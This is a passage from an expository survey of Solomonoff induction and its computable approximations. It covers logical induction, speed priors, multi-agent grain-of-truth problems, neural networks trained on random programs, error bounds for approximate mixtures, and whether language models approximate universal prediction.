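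A reflective oracle answers at random in such cases, whereas a logical inductor's prices are deterministic and computable, and the remaining error is too small for its traders to detect. A logical inductor also learns to expect no predictable change in its beliefs, as its current price for a sentence approaches its own expectation of the later price.

### Domination in the limit

A logical inductor can also predict data. Add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, with no axioms about them, and let each stand for one bit of a sequence. Let P∞(x) be the price that "the sequence begins with x" approaches as the days pass. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ dominates the universal prior M:

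P∞(x) > C · M(x)

for every string x and some fixed C above zero. P∞ therefore has Solomonoff's regret bound, with an extra constant of log₂(1/C) bits.

M, however, does not dominate P∞. P∞ gives positive probability to the set of all consistent ways of deciding every sentence of arithmetic. No program with coin tosses can print such a list of decisions with positive probability, so M gives this set probability zero.

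But the theorem applies only to the limiting prices, which are limit computable. The prices on any given day need not dominate M, and by Putnam's argument no computable predictor can.

Logical induction also has no counterpart to Solomonoff's bound, which limits the total error even though the errors may come late. A logical inductor remains one even if all its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with zeros, so the criterion guarantees nothing about the first million days.

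No computable function can even give a deadline, for each theorem and each level below $1 (such as 99 cents), after which the theorem's price stays above that level. With such a function, a program could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. A provable sentence has a proof and never misses a deadline. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below $1, so it eventually misses one. But no program can decide provability in general.

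Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction and don't intend it for practical use. They think the theory could still inspire practical methods, as Solomonoff's idea of weighing many predictors has done. That hope is reasonable, but the theorems alone give no reason to trust the probability the algorithm assigns to a particular sentence on a particular day.

### Every bounded predictor has a costlier opponent

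Filan and colleagues use Putnam's construction to prove that no program can approximate either speed prior in polynomial time. If one could, the sequence that defeats the prior would also be computable in polynomial time, but the prior's bound allows only about log n errors on such a sequence.

The same reasoning applies to a logical inductor. If its prices were computable in polynomial time, a trader could calculate them in advance. It could buy the self-referring sentence with a threshold of 50 cents whenever the price was below 50 cents, and sell it otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents on each trade, and could limit its risk by waiting for one trade to settle before making the next.

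Vladimir Vovk showed in 1989 that a polynomial-time predictor can still learn a smaller class of sources. For any polynomial time limit fixed in advance, some such predictor learns the simple sources that run within that limit. With a limit of n², it may fail to learn a source that needs n³ steps. The Kt prior doesn't require choosing a limit, but predicting with it takes more than polynomial time. Both predictors take longer to run than the sources they are guaranteed to learn.

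### Two agents with the same limits

This gap brings back the grain-of-truth problem for agents that run on real computers. Suppose two AIXItl-like agents consider opponents with programs of up to 20 bits that take up to 1,000 steps per move. Each agent needs about a billion steps per move to try all these programs, so each is outside the other's class. If both raise the time limit to a billion steps, each needs about 10^15 steps and is still outside the other's class. An agent with much more computing time could model the other, but two agents with equal time can't model each other this way.

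Logical induction avoids part of the problem, because a trader only has to write down the sentence "my opponent shows heads in round n", not run the opponent. If the opponent shows heads half the time, and no efficient method can pick out rounds where heads is more or less common, the price converges to 50 cents. That is the right forecast in matching pennies, even for an opponent that takes longer to run than any of the traders. However, a logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions.

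Vanessa Kosoy's approach is designed for agents. It drops the oracle and lets hypotheses constrain the environment without fully predicting it. She pointed out that an agent can't simulate an equally powerful opponent but may still notice facts about its behaviour. For instance, the hypothesis "the second bit is the opposite of the first" doesn't assign a probability to the first bit. Each hypothesis is a program that may toss coins and consult a list of unknown answers, about which the agent assumes nothing. Shorter programs get more weight, as in Solomonoff's prior, and one can limit each program's time, memory or number of queries.

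A hypothesis that takes little computation can be true of an opponent that takes a lot. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies computes for a billion steps before each move but never shows heads twice in a row. A very short program can state this rule. An agent that wins by matching can show tails whenever the opponent has just shown heads and toss a coin otherwise. If the opponent shows heads in a third of the rounds, the agent wins every round that follows heads and half of the others, which is two thirds of all rounds.

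This is a more realistic requirement than a full grain of truth, because the agent needs only a true and useful statement about its opponent. But to prove that her agents converge to an equilibrium, Kosoy would have to find, for each game, a computable constraint that the other agents' behaviour satisfies. The agents must also commit to their whole policy in advance, because minimising worst-case regret again after each observation can lead to different choices. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so finding that policy may take exponential time even when every hypothesis is quick to compute. Kosoy postponed the search for efficient versions.

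## Neural networks trained on the output of random programs

The speed priors and AIXItl are too slow to use because they search through programs every time they predict. Another approach does most of the computing in advance by training a neural network to predict the output of random programs. Each prediction then takes only one pass through the network. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) tests how close ordinary networks can get to Solomonoff induction in this way.

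### Sampling from a universal machine

Running a universal machine on random coin flips samples from Solomonoff's prior, but some programs run forever and some outputs never end. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore gave each program 200 memory cells and stopped it after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. Their machine, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions, which move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, jump between matching brackets, and print. It skips unmatched brackets, so every string of instructions is a valid program.

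Few random programs print anything interesting. Drawing programs from a non-uniform distribution raised the share of interesting ones by a factor of 137. The prior provably remains universal if the distribution is computable, loses no probability, gives every finite input a positive probability and gives each individual infinite input probability zero. It is then the ordinary universal prior of some other universal machine. The condition that no probability is lost is important. Suppose an ℓ-bit program had weight 4^(−ℓ), which counts length twice, as Schmidhuber's speed prior does. The probability given to the next toss of a fair coin would then fall below 1/3 infinitely often.

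### Why log loss leads to the mixture

Suppose half of the training sequences consist entirely of ones and a fair coin generates the rest. Three quarters of all sequences then start with 1, and the second symbol is also 1 in (1/2 + 1/8) / (3/4) = 5/6 of these. To minimise its average log loss after a first 1, a network must therefore assign probability 5/6 to another 1. A Bayesian who knew the two hypotheses would give "all ones" a posterior weight of 2/3 and make the same prediction, 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. The network only has to match the frequencies in its training data to make this prediction, without calculating a posterior.

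In general, if a mixture ξ generates the training data, the average total log loss of a predictor ρ is

entropy of ξ + Kullback-Leibler divergence of ρ from ξ

Training can't change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence, which is zero only when ρ equals ξ. In the example, a network that predicts 1/2 after the first 1 has a loss of 1 bit at that step. The entropy there is 0.65 bits, so the divergence is 0.35 bits. When the data come from random programs, ξ is a time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues also ignored the loss after a program's output ended, which makes the normalised prior the target. A network reaches this target only with unlimited data, enough capacity to represent the mixture and a training method that finds it.

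### What the networks learned

The experiment compared five kinds of network. Plain recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, and LSTMs are recurrent networks that retain information for longer. Two other recurrent designs had external memory, one in the form of a stack and the other a tape. The last was the Transformer, the design behind large language models, which can look back directly at earlier symbols. Each kind came in three sizes, and the largest Transformer had only six layers. Each network trained on 64 million sequences.

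The researchers also trained networks on two simpler kinds of data. They tested each network on 6,000 sequences and measured its regret, which is how much its log loss exceeded that of the true source.

| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result at 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Bits whose probabilities depend on up to 24 preceding bits | The exact Bayesian mixture for such sources | The largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close |
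| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The correct answers | The largest Transformer did best by a clear margin |
| Output of random programs | An upper bound on Solomonoff's loss | Every kind of network beat the bound, and larger networks generally did better |

The first result is the strongest evidence that a network can learn to behave like a Bayesian mixture, because the network can be compared with the exact mixture. The exact mixture isn't available for random programs, so the researchers used an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. They took the program that generated each output, removed its useless instructions and calculated the probability of the shortened program. By dominance, the predictor's loss is at most minus the logarithm of that probability. The networks had a lower loss than this bound without seeing the programs, but the bound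 is loose, so the result doesn't show how close they came to the ideal.

Networks trained on random programs also did better than chance on the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, although the gain in accuracy was small, and LSTMs transferred best to the simple random sources.

The networks were much less reliable on longer sequences. At 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers failed on both the simple random sources and the algorithmic tasks, while LSTMs did best on the random sources. This is a serious gap because Solomonoff's convergence theorem concerns infinite sequences. A trained network is also a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence on which its predictions fail at every step. Grau-Moya and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee universality.

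### The cost of being slightly wrong

Any real network will differ somewhat from the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much this can matter. Suppose the predictor's divergence from the mixture is at most η bits in total over the whole sequence. On a source with prior weight w, they prove that

total squared error ≤ ln 2 · (√log₂(1/w) + √(η/w))²

The error here adds up the squares for every possible symbol, so for bits it is twice the quantity in Solomonoff's bound. With η = 0, the formula reduces to the usual bound of ln 2 · log₂(1/w). With any positive η, the total is still finite, but the term η/w can be very large for a source with a small weight.

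The average case is far better. If test sources turn up as often as they did in training, the approximation raises the expected total error by at most η · ln 2. Li and Teng also cover the cases in between. If no source is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the predictor's extra error, relative to the Bayesian mixture for the test sources, is at most ln 2 · (√log₂ C + √(Cη))². A test on a single source of weight w corresponds to C = 1/w. For η = 0.01, the limits are:

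| C | Limit for the exact mixture | Limit for the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 7,600 |

The large number in the last row is a realistic worst case. Suppose the opening of a deterministic sequence has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. A predictor could copy the mixture everywhere except after that opening, where it gives both symbols probability 1/2 for the next 10,000 steps. Each changed step adds at most one bit of divergence, in one training sequence out of a million, so η is at most 0.01. But on that sequence, each changed step has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of 5,000. The average over all training sources rises by no more than 0.005, so the fault would hardly show in an average test score.

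Li and Teng prove that with a universal mixture, infinitely many computable sources are exposed to errors of this order. Each extra bit of complexity adds one bit to the exact predictor's bound on log loss but doubles the harm an approximation can do. Changing the universal machine also matters more for an approximation than for the exact prior. If the complexities assigned by the two machines differ by up to 20 bits, the bound may multiply η by 4^20, about a trillion.

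Sources known to be important can be given a larger share of the training data. If a source of weight one in a million makes up 1% of the data instead, and the network again comes within 0.01 bits of the new mixture, the limit falls from about 7,600 to 8.9. Li and Teng see this as a reason to generate extra training data for important but rare tasks.

However, η is a total for the whole sequence, so an excess loss of only 0.01 bits per symbol gives η = 2.56 after 256 symbols. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proves that no computable predictor stays within a fixed divergence of a universal mixture at every length. By Li and Teng's bound, such a predictor would have a finite total error on every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. When the target is a universal mixture, the bounds can therefore apply to a real network only up to some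 length. Li and Teng analyse finite training sets only for test sequences as long as the training ones, and leave longer sequences as an open problem.

### When the predictor also acts

An agent that plans with a learned predictor chooses the situations in which the predictor is used, and it may favor those where the predictions are too optimistic.

Suwandi shows that rare tasks and rare actions can compound. Suppose a certain task made up one training episode in 1,000, and the data collector pulled a certain lever in one episode in 100. After training, the agent faces this task and always pulls the lever. The first observation is the same for every task, the second reveals which task it is, and the agent must then predict the third. Only one training episode in 100,000 reached that point, so an error there counts 100,000 times as much in use as it did in training. Before the observations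 reveal the task, the factor is only 100, because training on other tasks covers the same situation.

As in Li and Teng's result, errors of this multiplied size can occur in infinitely many of the computable environments in a universal mixture. For each target and time limit, a computable predictor can have the same fault, so the fault doesn't come from uncomputability.

Large prediction errors need not ruin a plan if the agent rarely reaches the situations where they occur. Let total reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the probability, under the exact mixture, of reaching a situation more than c times as common under the agent's policy as in training. The predictor's estimate of the policy's value is then wrong by at most

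δ + √(ln 2 · c · η / 2)

With δ = 0.02, c = 100 and η = 0.0001, that is about 0.08. Because of the square root, halving the second term requires an η one quarter as large.

Perfect accuracy on the training data isn't enough either. Suppose the training data contain only a safe action with an average reward of 0.5, and an untried action would give 0.9. A predictor can have η = 0 and still forecast 0.1 for the untried action. An agent that trusts this predictor stays with the safe action and earns 0.4 less than it could, much like the Bayesian with two levers. Here, though, the approximation is at fault, because the exact mixture would have recommended the better action.

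### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Developers also train language models with log loss, but on human text instead of the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that these models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt could be a sign of approximate Solomonoff induction. This is only an analogy, because the theorem about log loss implies only that an ideally trained model matches the distribution of its training text, and nobody has shown that this distribution weights programs by length.

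Wan and Mei (2025) make the stronger claim that reducing a language model's loss approximates Solomonoff's prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) disputes this but accepts the construction behind it. To make a program that prints a text, Wan and Mei combine a trained model with a compressed version of the text, the information needed to decode it, and a random seed. Solomonoff's prior counts such programs, so their total weight is a lower bound on the probability it assigns to the text. If a better model shortens the compressed text by ten bits, the program's weight rises about a thousandfold.

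This much is proved, but the rising lower bound may still be a tiny fraction of the prior, which also counts every other program that prints the text. Zenil and colleagues point out that Wan and Mei's later version explicitly assumes that the bound is close to the prior. The claim that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction depends on this assumption, which the construction doesn't establish.

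The theoretical argument against the claim uses the same division of log loss into entropy and divergence. The best possible predictor reproduces the training distribution, whatever it is, and no term in the loss gives extra weight to short programs. In the experiment with random programs, that weighting came from the machine that generated the data. More computing power brings a network closer to the training distribution but doesn't change that distribution. Zenil and colleagues concede that a network might still learn something like Solomonoff induction internally, so they prove only that log loss alone doesn't require it.

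They also reject good compression as evidence. A standard compressor finds repeated strings and uneven frequencies, but it would barely compress the binary digits of π, which a short program can print. In one of their experiments, an exact mixture for simple random sources predicted the next bit much better than a Transformer but was no better at extrapolating beyond the training range or identifying the rule that produced the data.

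Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models had to continue streams of digits produced by a known class of small programs, and their log loss was compared with that of a counting rule similar to Laplace's. The log loss of a mixture that gives the rule a weight of 0.1 can exceed the rule's by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, every model had lost more than the rule, and the excess ranged from 4.5 bits for the best model to 128 bits for the worst, with a median of 36.5. On streams of 256 symbols, the excess levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three best models but kept growing for others.

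These results rule out a mixture with a weight of 0.1 on the counting rule, but a mixture with a weight of 1/1000 could trail the rule by ten bits. The three best models are therefore compatible with some Bayesian mixture. The models that kept falling further behind the rule are harder to reconcile with one, although 256 symbols can't show that the gap would grow forever. Digit streams from small programs may also be rare in the models' training data, and Li and Teng's theorem allows large errors on rare sources even when a model is good on average. The measurements count against the claim that these models are already universal predictors, but they are weaker evidence about larger systems. Zenil and colleagues consider Fable and Astra better candidates for universal prediction because they regard both as hybrids that also build and test explicit models.

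*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) raises a different objection, which also applies to Young's own earlier work. Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, whereas a language model learns from a large collection of separate documents. Joining the documents into one sequence adds information that wasn't in them, such as their order. Young instead puts a prior over universal priors and updates it after each document. The total excess error over the collection is then bounded by the complexity of whatever generates the documents, so the average per document shrinks to zero as the collection grows. Young proves that this method is equivalent to Solomonoff induction on individual sequences. The method describes an ideal for training but doesn't show that any network approximates it.

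### Can an uncomputable ideal guide practice?

Solomonoff thought his prior could serve as a "gold standard" for methods of induction, but Sterkenburg doubts that it offers machine learning much guidance. The prior's distinctive merit is that it can learn every computable source. No computable approximation can do this, and the theory doesn't determine which approximation will do better in the short term. He thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

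Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that Neth described in 2023. When critics object that the prior is uncomputable, its defenders point to computable approximations. They respond to the objection that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine by saying that different versions converge to the same predictions on computable sources. But two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions, so the defenders can't use both answers together.

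In a 2025 study, Mingard and colleagues set a neural network's parameters at random and recorded which logical function it computed. Simple functions were much more common, with probabilities that roughly followed 2^(−complexity), where complexity was measured by a standard compression method. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to treating this measure as a stand-in for Solomonoff's. He thinks researchers should ask which data suit this particular bias.

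In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat Universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the endpoint of a continuum that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence. AIXI sets an upper bound on AI progress but doesn't determine how quickly real systems will approach it. To estimate that speed, Genewein and colleagues extrapolate trends in hardware, investment and algorithms, which together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. AIXI is a poor guide to one of their four routes to superintelligence, a large collective of AI agents, because its guarantees don't cover environments that contain agents as powerful as itself.

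In reply to sceptics, Ebtekar and colleagues argue that no one can explain successful generalisation without some universal prior. With arithmetic modulo 19, the data in their earlier example fit both f(x) = x, which predicts f(0) = 0, and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which predicts f(0) = 9. According to statistical learning theory, one should choose from a small class of functions to avoid fitting accidental patterns in the data. But each of these functions belongs to a class of only 361 functions, so class size gives no reason to prefer f(x) = x.

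Evolution still needs a starting bias. Suppose each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function, and only those that answer x to the input x survive. If every function was equally common at the start, the survivors of inputs 4, 8 and 11 have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving a new input. They do better only if suitable functions were more common at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues' preference for accessible predictors would supply such a bias.

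This argument shows that learning needs a bias from outside the data, which Sterkenburg accepts, but it doesn't show that a developer gains much by aiming for a universal bias. Li and Teng's bounds can help a developer decide which sources to add to the training data, but they hold for any countable mixture, universal or not. In practice, universality adds a way to generate very varied data, and in Grau-Moya and colleagues' tests this brought only a small gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks. The ideal is more useful for working out what an approximation can lose than for choosing among approximations, because that choice still requires knowing something about the sources a predictor will have to predict.
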